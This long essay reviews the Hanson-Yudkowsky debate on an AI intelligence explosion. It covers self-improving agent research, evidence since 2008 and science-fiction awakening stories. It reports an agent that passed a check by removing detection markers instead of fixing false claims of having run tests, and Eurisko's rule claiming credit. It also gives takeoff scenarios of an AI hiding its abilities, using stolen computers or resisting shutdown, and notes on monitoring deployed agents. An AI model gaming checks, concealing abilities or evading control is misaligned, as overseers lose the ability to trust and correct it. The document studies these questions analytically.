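LessWrong's entry on seed AI calls the Gödel machine a rigorous specification for an AI that improves itself. Eurisko's rule H59, which claimed credit for other rules' discoveries, could not have survived in a Gödel machine, because claiming that credit doesn't increase the reward.

The proofs are hard to find. If a proof has thirty steps, with ten choices at each step, there are 10^30 candidates. A computer that checked a billion every second would need about thirty trillion years to check them all. A proof about a large program would be far longer, and a machine would need good heuristics to find it, so it would face the same problem as Eurisko.

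A Gödel machine also has to prove something about the world. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI installs a faster memory. Whether the new memory is better depends on what the AI will need to remember, and no axiom is likely to settle that. Tests could show that the new memory usually works better, but a Gödel machine would have to prove that the change raises its expected reward, using assumptions about its future that might be wrong. Kurt Gödel also showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful changes may therefore have no proof, and Schmidhuber accepted that his machine would have to ignore them.

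The Gödel machine avoids harmful changes to the extent that its axioms are correct, but as a result it hardly ever changes. It has remained mostly a theoretical design.

### Programs that use language models to edit themselves

More recent programs use tests instead of proofs, and a language model instead of Eurisko's simple rules. In *Self-Taught Optimizer*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then ran it on itself. The program got better over several rounds with GPT-4, but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The loop was the same in both cases, which fits Yudkowsky's view that the result depends on how good the editor is.

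In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent looked at records of tasks it had failed, then proposed and made a change to its own code. The researchers' system tested the new agent on programming problems and kept it in an archive if it still worked. Any agent in the archive could become the parent of the next one, so a change that looked poor at first might still lead to a better agent later.

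After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents were never used to make further improvements. That run ended with a lower score, which is direct evidence that the recursion helped.

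But the language model never changed. People also chose the tests and wrote the rules for selecting parents, which the agents could not edit. The run stopped after 80 rounds, so it doesn't show where the gains would have levelled off. An agent that only rewrites the tools around a fixed model is presumably limited by that model.

Another agent failed in a similar way to Eurisko's H59. The researchers asked it to stop falsely claiming that it had run tests. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that their software used to detect such claims, which changed the measurement without fixing the problem.

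*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar rise, from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench problems. The agent improved little on reasoning problems, where the underlying model already accounted for most of the performance.

Both projects treated skill at programming as skill at self-improvement. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often wrong, because an agent with a high score may have descendants that do badly. They got better results by judging an agent partly on how its descendants performed. This matters for the argument about recursion because a rising test score doesn't show that a program is getting better at improving itself.

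None of these programs altered the language model they relied on. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) did so indirectly. People give AlphaEvolve a program and an automatic way to score it, and Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes. The system keeps the best versions and uses Gemini to change them further. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known general method had needed 49. It also found a 23% speedup for one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%.

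These two figures imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and said that improvements took months to feed back into the next version. A single 1% saving is far too small to sustain a loop of self-improvement, though a system that found hundreds of them, in every part of the work, might sustain one.

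## How have the two sides' claims fared since 2008?

Much of the 2008 debate was about an AI that nobody has built yet, so that part remains open. But Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how AI research makes progress, who would do it, and how far ahead one project could get, and there is now evidence on those points.

| Subject | Yudkowsky's expectation | Hanson's expectation | Record so far |
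|---|---|---|---|
| What makes AI better | A few deep insights, since hardware is already ample | Accumulated knowledge and many small advances | Simple, general methods, with huge amounts of data and computing power |
| Who builds it | Possibly a small team | Many well-funded groups | Large companies |
| The leader's advantage | One project leaves the rest far behind | Rivals copy and keep up | Small in public ratings, but no takeoff has tested it |
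| Passing the human level | Probably a jump | Gradual | Quick on some tasks, slow on others |
| AI's help with AI research | Becomes the main source of progress | Not obviously different from other tools | Growing fast, probably not yet self-sustaining |
| What comes first | Hand-coded AI | Probably emulations | Trained neural networks |
| Warning | Little or none | Enough for others to react | Plenty of public attention, before any takeoff |
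| A jump within weeks or hours | Likely | Very unlikely | Nobody has observed one |

The claim about emulations is the easiest to check. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems already do useful research. But Hanson expected emulation to take two to six decades, so even his earliest date hasn't passed. Yudkowsky's claim isn't quite right either. Programmers write the code that trains a neural network, but the network's abilities come from training, so today's systems resemble Good's 1965 design more than the seed AI of 2001.

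### AlphaGo Zero

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over new evidence in October 2017, after the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and looked ahead by playing many partly random continuations to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero had a single network. It learned without games by human experts or features of the game hand-picked by programmers. It repeatedly played against itself and learned from the results which moves were likely to win. After three days it passed the human level, and it became the strongest version up to that time.

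Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero favoured his side. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he recalled that Hanson had put more weight on accumulated knowledge than on architecture. People had spent centuries working out how to play Go, and AlphaGo Zero played better without any of that knowledge. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on components from many other firms, but DeepMind needed very few. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build the program, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's unusual expertise, or both.

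Yudkowsky was also struck by the speed of progress in Go. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to far surpassing human players, and no program had to redesign itself for this to happen. He admitted that he hadn't predicted it and would have lost money betting against it, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

Hanson replied that he had never doubted the value of simple, general tools. Computer scientists have long had superhuman methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. But programmers solve most problems by combining many tools, and their main difficulty is managing the resulting complexity. A FOOM would require one small system to beat the rest of the world at a range of tasks about as broad as the whole economy. Hanson doubted that any final simple tool would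 make this possible. He considered AI progress slow when averaged over all fields, and he had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

Go suits this kind of learning because a computer can represent the whole state of the game, the legal moves are limited, and the rules always determine who has won. Lenat had the same advantage with Traveller. AlphaGo Zero could produce as many games as it needed without collecting knowledge from people. Its success is good evidence that a machine can replace centuries of human learning where it can generate its own experience. It is much weaker evidence about medicine or business, where experience is slow and expensive to gather.

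Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. In the post MIRI published, he asked anyone who relied on the objection to write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it. Hanson thought the best evidence would be the complexity of broad, capable systems, once people had built some. One reader who found Hanson more convincing said he would change his mind if AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complex.

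### Insight, data and computing power

By that standard, language models have mostly supported Yudkowsky's case. All current frontier models use the same basic design, the Transformer, according to *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Models with this one design now write code, answer questions about law and propose experiments, and they haven't needed Hanson's large collection of specialised components to do so.

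But the models learn from enormous amounts of human-written text, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. The report also describes most progress between the rare big ideas as incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This is close to what Hanson meant by many small advances.

In a written discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn in September 2021, Yudkowsky said that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a reason to expect further surprises in the same direction. His remark was also a concession about how AI would advance, because in 2008 he thought that hardware was far ahead of theory and that the missing piece was a deep insight into intelligence. Researchers have since produced broadly useful AI without much of a theory of intelligence, largely by training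 bigger networks. Yudkowsky called the abilities of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, general but oddly shallow, and he still expected somebody to find the deeper kind. His claim about insight may prove right about a future system, but it was a poor guide to how the present ones were developed.

Computing power has mattered at least as much as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Seven years of growth at that rate would multiply computation by about 16,000 to 78,000. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 on one basic measure by a factor of 700. The comparison is rough because companies have published little about their training runs since 2024.

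The two sources of progress are also hard to separate. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent algorithms help large models much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with an equation:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the AI's capability, A the quality of its algorithms and T the computation used to train it. Suppose A and T are both 100, so that C is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 100, so better algorithms don't help here without more computation. Doubling T alone raises C to 20,000, and doubling both raises it to 40,000.

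Nobody claims that AI research is quite like that. Researchers may have found methods that suit large computers simply because they had large computers and were looking for ways to use them. If so, a team with less money might still find a different kind of method, and a version of Yudkowsky's view could still be right.

### Small teams and large budgets

In 2001 the Singularity Institute hoped to build a seed AI with a small private team, and this part of the early view has fared worst. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025.

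Most of the computing power doesn't go into the models that companies release. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a public model. A small team would therefore have trouble finding out which of its ideas worked, as well as training the final model.

AlphaGo Zero used only four of Google's specialized chips, so a strong system can be cheap in a narrow field. Systems with broad abilities have been expensive. Somebody may find a way to build them for much less, but the people most likely to do so currently work for companies that could also afford to use the method on a very large scale.

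A large company is still one project, however. Yudkowsky's claim about locality required one system to outpace the rest of the world, and the basement was only the most vivid example of where this could happen. In 2021 he described a possible scenario that begins inside DeepMind. An AI there helps to build smaller AIs. Its successor redesigns itself and improves so much that the excited staff give it ten times the computing power. It then becomes smart enough to conceal its abilities, and continues on stolen computers. Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat this as his only scenario. Because the project has a large budget from the start, evidence against the basement scenario doesn't count against this one.

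### The leader and its rivals

So far, no company has kept a large public lead. Stanford HAI reports ratings from the Arena Leaderboard, where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. If the points work as in chess, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were further behind, with 1,449 and 1,424, but voters would still prefer Anthropic's model to theirs only about 58% and 61% of the time.

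Information has also spread roughly as Hanson expected. Four of the ten highest-rated models were open-weight, so anyone could download the trained network. The best closed model was 3.3% ahead of the best open one, up from 0.5% in August 2024. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that AI projects shared hardly anything their systems had learned. Downloading a network shares everything it has learned at once, though not the methods that produced it. Several leading companies have stopped disclosing their training code, model sizes and training times, which makes copying harder.

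Votes on answers are a fairly weak test of locality. Users can rate two models almost equally even when one is much better at AI research, and companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. More importantly, a lead of a few months that is harmless while progress is slow would be enormous if ability doubled every few days. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power if AI progress began to sustain its own acceleration. The evidence so far supports Hanson's account of an industry that trades, copies and competes, but the two sides were arguing about whether such an industry would survive a takeoff.

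### Christiano's fast but continuous takeoff

Some people who took the dangers of AI as seriously as Yudkowsky did rejected his claim of a sudden jump. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration, and expected the latter. As a test, he predicted that the world economy would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

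Christiano's slow takeoff is slow only by comparison with FOOM. At 3% annual growth, the economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano stressed that a slow takeoff would have larger effects sooner, because the world would already be changing rapidly when the first superintelligent AI arrived.

His argument can be set out in three steps:

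1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI would also transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as great.
3. So the incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that has already changed, and its makers won't have nearly as large an advantage over everyone else.

The jump from chimpanzees to humans looks like a counterexample, since a modest change in brains had immense effects. Christiano answered that natural selection had never optimized chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do try to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to rise more steadily.

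Yudkowsky attacked the second step in 2021, arguing that an underlying ability could improve smoothly while its consequences arrived all at once. He said that a design with 95% of the necessary technology need not have even 10% of the effect. He could think of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and had a tenth of its success. A nuclear pile did almost sustain a reaction before the first one succeeded, but only an hour before. He also thought an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, while one that could hide everything would act.

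These examples show that the second step isn't a general law, but they don't show that AI will be an exception. Competition also gives companies strong reasons to build and sell the intermediate versions. But Yudkowsky also replied that regulation and slow adoption might keep those versions from having much effect on the economy. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

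Economic data haven't yet settled the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Christiano's prediction that a four-year doubling will precede a one-year doubling can't be tested yet, because neither has happened. Yudkowsky's scenario is even harder to test, because he expects ordinary growth right up to the end. The essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people rely too much on economic growth to define these questions.

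Measurements of the AI systems themselves are more informative. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later the figure was about an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. The length had been doubling about every seven months, but has recently doubled about every four.

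This looks much more like Christiano's curve than a single leap. There were many intermediate models, and people used them. But it took only about two years to get from a few minutes to more than a full working day, and most people in 2008 would not have called that gradual.

On some individual tasks, AI passed the human level very quickly. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should expect similar speedups in real training runs. Even so, the models went from just below the researcher's level to far above it in under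 a year, much as Yudkowsky would have expected.

AI models' research judgment is uneven. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An AI with such uneven abilities doesn't pass "the human level" at a single point. Both debaters sometimes wrote as if there were one threshold, and this has been one of the less useful parts of the old vocabulary.

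### AI that works on AI

When Hanson gave the example of Engelbart, Yudkowsky answered that the tool would have to be a mind that could take over the engineers' own work. AI companies now have tools that do a good deal of that work.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

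One experiment gave Claude the whole research problem of finding out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on it for about a week and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

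In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none was at AL5.

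The figures all come from a company that sells the AI, and it based the index on its own internal records, such as Slack messages. Outsiders may soon be able to check the figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from several other organisations access comparable to its employees'. Outside checks would be useful because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues point to an influential 2025 study that found AI made engineers less productive.

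AI can also do a large share of the work without making research much faster overall. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not believe it was moving twice as fast. This can be true even if many people do produce four times as much. If AI makes two-thirds of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes half as long. If it helps with less than two-thirds, the speedup is smaller than twofold. Anthropic has already run into one such limit, since people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, which is an example within one company of Häggström's point about external logistics.

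The speed of AI progress alone wouldn't establish whether an intelligence explosion has begun either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with a number much like Yudkowsky's *k*, which determines whether an improvement grows or shrinks from one development cycle to the next. The number depends on how strong the feedback is relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, more productive research can speed up progress without changing the number, and the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone can see an acceleration.

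Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback itself and estimated that AI research is below the point where it would sustain its own acceleration. This somewhat supports Hanson's caution about the present, but the feedback seems to be getting stronger, as Yudkowsky expected.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay narrow. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as fast at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely outcome in the near term. Yudkowsky would then have been right in the 2008 debate about the feedback loop, and Hanson right that it doesn't quickly take over the whole economy.

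Forecasters were divided on how soon such an acceleration might come. In August 2025 experts gave a median chance of 20% that by 2029 "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's June report, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

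### Warning, and a jump within hours

The world has had much more notice than in the basement story. AI companies publish measurements of how much of their research they have automated, and newspapers report them. Ghaffary writes that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a slower pace, while President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as a hoax. Hanson was right that other people would see something coming, but they haven't agreed on a response. Yudkowsky predicted this in 2021, comparing it to governments' slow reaction to Covid.

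He would also say that the notice counts for little. In his scenarios, a sufficiently capable AI behaves well until it is almost certain to win, so the last and most dangerous stage produces no alarming signs. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on one internal platform at any time in August. A monitoring system checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. These checks may catch an AI that misbehaves carelessly, but they can't show that a much more capable one would be as easy to catch.

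No direct evidence supports or contradicts the claim about hours or weeks. All the trends above run over months. For example, the length of tasks that AI can manage doubles about every four months. Fitting the growth that Yudkowsky expected before nanotechnology into one week would require a doubling at least every 25 hours, more than a hundred times as fast. The two measures aren't the same, but no plausible conversion between them would close the gap.

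Yudkowsky doesn't think today's trends should settle the debate. In the 2021 discussion, he and Tallinn agreed on names for three stages. On the "slide", AI improves as people add computing power and refine their methods. At the "edge", it becomes able to keep improving by itself, and then comes the "fall" to superintelligence. Yudkowsky said his theory didn't strongly predict the speed of the slide, only that an AI that slid far enough would go over the edge. He was confident that this would happen to an AI well above John von Neumann's level, and less sure about lower levels. The measurements since 2008 all come from the slide. Hanson and Christiano would also expect a steady slide, so observing one doesn't show which side is right about the fall, or whether there is an edge.

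## Which awakening stories came first, and did the authors draw on them?

Science fiction readers knew the awakening plot, in which a machine suddenly becomes a mind and quickly escapes its makers' control, long before Yudkowsky wrote about seed AI. The fear behind it is even older. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a philosopher asks where consciousness begins and warns that people are giving machines more power every day and will end up as the inferior race. He expects this to take ages, but twentieth-century writers made it happen much faster.

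### Eight stories

In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines have long been able to think when aliens invade the solar system. The machines design something better than themselves, a being of pure force, and it defeats the invaders. Humans don't survive the war, and the machines' creation succeeds them without ever having rebelled.

Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), about one typed page long, opens with a man soldering the final connection between all the "monster" computers in the universe, as Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* recounts. Somebody asks the combined machine whether there is a God. It answers that there is one now, and lightning kills the man who jumps for the switch.

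In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1965), every telephone in the world rings at the same moment, shortly after satellites have joined the national networks into one. Telephone engineers work out that the network now has enough connections to behave like a brain, and that the ringing was its first cry. While they talk, it plays with the systems it is connected to, including banks and missiles, and by the time they think of switching it off, they can't.

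Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) has a friendlier machine. The authorities in a lunar colony keep adding hardware to their main computer until it has more artificial neurons than a human brain has neurons, and it wakes up. Only a repairman notices. The computer, Mike, joins a revolution against the colony's rulers and helps win it, because he already runs the telephones and the catapult that throws cargo to Earth.

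In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program that breaks into other computers, seeks more memory and tries to avoid detection. He believes he has destroyed it, but three years later it contacts him. By then it has spread through telephone lines to a large share of the computers in the United States and learned to hold a conversation.

In Greg Bear's "Blood Music", the intelligence arises in human cells rather than a computer. Bear published it as a story in June 1983 and expanded it into a novel in 1985. A biologist makes some of his own white blood cells intelligent and, when his employer tells him to destroy them, injects them into himself. The cells learn about his body, rebuild it and spread to other people.

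Skynet, in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), is a computer that the United States trusts with its defences. It comes to see all people as a threat and decides "in a microsecond" to exterminate them. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to turn it off, it starts a nuclear war.

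Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) opens with researchers who have found an archive billions of years old. They follow its recipes to build a network they believe they can contain. Something in the archive comes to life in the new machines, hides from the researchers while it grows, then destroys their base and begins to spread across the galaxy.

Colossus and HAL, the best-known dangerous computers of the 1960s, belong to the same family.

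| Work | How long the rise takes | Does the machine improve itself? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Evolution" | The last step takes place during one war | Yes, the machines design their successor |
| "Answer" | One question and its answer | No |
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" | Less than a day | It learns, but doesn't redesign itself |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | More than a year from the start of the plot to independence | No, people added the hardware |
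| *The Adolescence of P-1* | About three years | It learns and takes over more computers |
| "Blood Music" | Hours for the major changes, in Vinge's description | Yes, the cells alter themselves |
| The Terminator films | 25 days from switching on to self-awareness | It learns quickly, but nobody shows it redesigning itself |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Days, with the final spread less than an hour away | It grows into machines that people build for it |

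The fast stories mostly leave out recursive self-improvement. Brown's and Clarke's machines become powerful because somebody has already connected them to everything, and Skynet controls its missiles from the first day. Campbell's story, the oldest of the eight, comes closest to Good's later argument because his machines design a better machine. But they do so deliberately, and nobody is surprised that they can think.

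All eight stories fit the subject, so they can't show how common the plot was. A survey of computers in fiction, *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, singles out "Problem for Emmy" as a modern story that raises the question of consciousness. The computer Emmy, which has impressed its operators with very hard calculations, starts doing simple sums nobody asked for and then types "Who am I?" over and over. The survey also suggests that the public may have feared domination by machines more than science-fiction writers did.

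### What Good said about science fiction

Resemblances between these stories and the later arguments are easy to find, but it is much harder to establish who had read what. The best evidence is an author citing a story to make a particular point. Evidence that an author had read a story without citing it is weaker, since people read many things that don't affect their work. A resemblance alone may mean only that two people started from the same facts.

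Good directly followed his paragraph on the intelligence explosion with the remark that it was curious how seldom anyone made the point outside science fiction. He added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Barrat quotes another passage of the paper, in which Good granted that his remarks might look fanciful to some readers but called them "very real and urgent, and worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction".

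Good therefore knew that the idea, or something like it, had already appeared in fiction. He wrote as though it were a sound idea that had been left to a disreputable genre.

He didn't name the stories he had in mind, and he described only one plot, in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. This closely resembles Jackson Granholm's "Day of Reckoning", published in the magazine *Computers and Automation* in July 1956. In Ptak's (2011) summary, the operators of a hard-working computer called SUPERVAC ask it to describe in detail the design of its "superior successor". It begins to behave erratically, flashes its lights for about twelve hours, and finally reports that it reckons it has an excellent position where it is and won't give it up at this time.

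Good published an article in *Computers and Automation* in 1959, so he may well have seen Granholm's story there. This evidence is circumstantial, though. The joke isn't hard to invent, and somebody else may have used it too.

Good had already made the same point in his 1962 essay, without the story. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one, and he proposed the same remedy, letting it improve itself. His notes to that essay refer to work on learning machines, philosophy and the breeding of geniuses, but not to any fiction. He may have read the story between the two papers, or he may have already known it and thought it out of place in the first.

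The dates rule out most of the other candidates. According to the opening note of the 1965 paper, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the first draft in April 1963. Of the eight stories above, only Campbell's and Brown's had appeared by then. Good also traced his idea to a review he wrote in 1951, three years before Brown's "Answer" appeared. That leaves Campbell's "The Last Evolution", and there is no record that Good had read it.

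When David Banks interviewed him in 1993, Good gave a different account of where the paper came from. According to *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), he was "provoked" to write it by Donald Hebb's 1949 book on the brain and by the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network by Frank Rosenblatt that Good had evaluated for IBM. These sources explain the machine he proposed very well, but they explain the intelligence explosion less well because the 1951 review came years before the Perceptron. Although Good was speaking three decades after he wrote the paper, he had the opportunity to credit science fiction and talked about neural networks instead.

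### Good and *2001*

Good's best-documented connection with a particular work of fiction is as an adviser, not as a reader drawing on it. Stanley Kubrick consulted him during the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), according to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*. Virginia Tech, which holds his papers, also calls him a consultant to Kubrick and dates this work to before his move to America in 1967. A photograph in Banks's interview shows Good at the studios in Hertfordshire while the film was in production.

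Part of Good's contribution to *2001: A Space Odyssey* was an interview. He was one of 21 scientists whom Kubrick had questioned about the future in 1966 for a prologue to the film. *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic* (Barnes, 2005) explains that Kubrick mainly wanted to persuade audiences that extraterrestrial life was a respectable scientific question, though some of the scientists also discussed "ultra-intelligent" computers. Kubrick cut the prologue, and the footage seems to be lost, but his assistant Tony Frewin found the transcripts and edited them for a book. Good, who was still alive in 2005, stood by his suggestion that computers might have personality traits. He said that his Windows 98 computer told lies and often forced him to shut it down improperly, which in a human "would be called neurotic".

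The transcripts show that an argument very like Good's was circulating among Kubrick's interviewees. Scraps from the Loft reproduces part of the interview with Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University. Feinberg hoped that the superintelligent machine would not literally be "mankind's last invention", and mentioned that some people worried the machines might decide humans were unnecessary, though he didn't expect this. He argued that machines have no motives except those we give them, so even if they began to improve themselves or invent new things, the results would be our inventions as much as theirs.

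Feinberg may have taken the phrase from Good's paper, published the year before, from the interviewer, or from someone else who had read the paper. He doesn't name a source in the transcript.

Clarke named Good in the novel of *2001*, which he wrote alongside the film. *Irving John (Jack) Good*, a biography on the IEEE Computer Society's history site, quotes the passage, which explains how HAL came to think. In the 1980s, Clarke wrote, Good and Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, had shown how neural networks "could be generated automatically", so that people could grow artificial brains much as a human brain develops. Good later wished that Clarke had given the date as the 1990s.

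This citation is fairly accurate, since a machine that grows its own neural network is close to the design in Good's 1965 paper. Virginia Tech's archivists go further and suppose that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good". The novel supports that for HAL's brain but not for his behaviour. HAL turns on a spaceship's crew and never designs a better machine, so the story leaves out the part of the paper that made Good famous.

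HAL also came too late to have given Good the idea for his 1965 paper. Clarke and Kubrick drew on Good when they created HAL.

Some resemblances from these years probably have a common source. Heinlein compared Mike's hardware with the ten billion or so neurons in a human brain, and Good used the same number in 1962 to estimate what an intelligent machine would cost. It was a standard figure for the brain, so neither needed to get it from the other. Clarke's telephone network becomes a mind much as Mike does, when its connections pass some number. Writers could have got this idea from popular accounts of the brain and the computer, which often compared the two.

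### Vinge's two careers

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction from the mid-1960s, so the question of whether a scientist borrowed from fiction hardly applies to him. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* appeared the year before his 1993 talk on the Singularity.

In the talk, Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers, who faced an "opaque wall" across the near future, had perhaps "felt the first concrete impact" of the coming change. He had faced the same problem himself long before.

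The problem went back to one of Vinge's first published stories. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, lists "Bookworm, Run!", which appeared in *Analog* in March 1966 and whose hero is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence with the help of a computer. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human to receive the same treatment. Vinge recalled that when he proposed it to *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, Campbell told him that he couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else. Campbell had himself written "The Last Evolution" more than thirty years before.

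Campbell told Vinge that an author can't write convincing thoughts for a character much cleverer than himself. Vinge later turned this practical objection into a claim about forecasting in general. This connects Campbell, who wrote the earliest of the eight stories, "The Last Evolution", to Vinge's Singularity essay, but it doesn't show that Vinge had read the story.

*A Fire Upon the Deep* avoids the objection with an invented law of physics. Superhuman minds can exist only in the galaxy's outer zones, so most of the book can follow characters a reader understands. Vinge describes the awakening in the prologue, briefly and mostly from outside.

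Vinge's 1993 citation of Bear is the clearest case in this history of an argument for a hard takeoff that refers to a story. After his remark about the blink of an eye, Vinge pointed readers to "Blood Music" as a picture of the major changes happening within hours. He also listed Bear among the works that had spread recognition of the coming change. SF Encyclopedia notes the connection too, and points out that the trigger in Bear's story is biological technology, not a computer.

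Vinge was still using "Blood Music" as an example twelve years later. On his slides for the 2005 talk, he defined a hard takeoff as one that takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes without obvious precursors, and "Blood Music" was the only work he listed to illustrate it. For the soft takeoff, he listed two non-fiction books, by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and a novel, Charles Stross's *Accelerando*.

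Vinge used the story as an illustration rather than as evidence. In 1993 he wrote that Bear "paints a picture", and in 2005 he said separately that there were reasons to think a hard takeoff plausible or even likely. He can't have got the idea of the Singularity from Bear, because he had published the core of his view in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, five months before Bear's story came out. He seems to have cited the story because nothing else suited him as well for telling an audience what a takeoff within hours would look like.

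He treated the subject partly as material for stories. In the slides, he suggests that a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as the climax of an arms race, or even as an accidental "marketing coup". He wrote that there were lots of fun stories here, but few that anyone would want to be part of.

Vinge's 2005 slides mix fiction and research. His list of works on the possibility that AI succeeds includes Good's 1965 paper and *The End of Man?*, a book by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, writing as Olof Johanneson. On improving human minds through computers, he cited Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962), the earliest story he knew about linking a brain to a computer.

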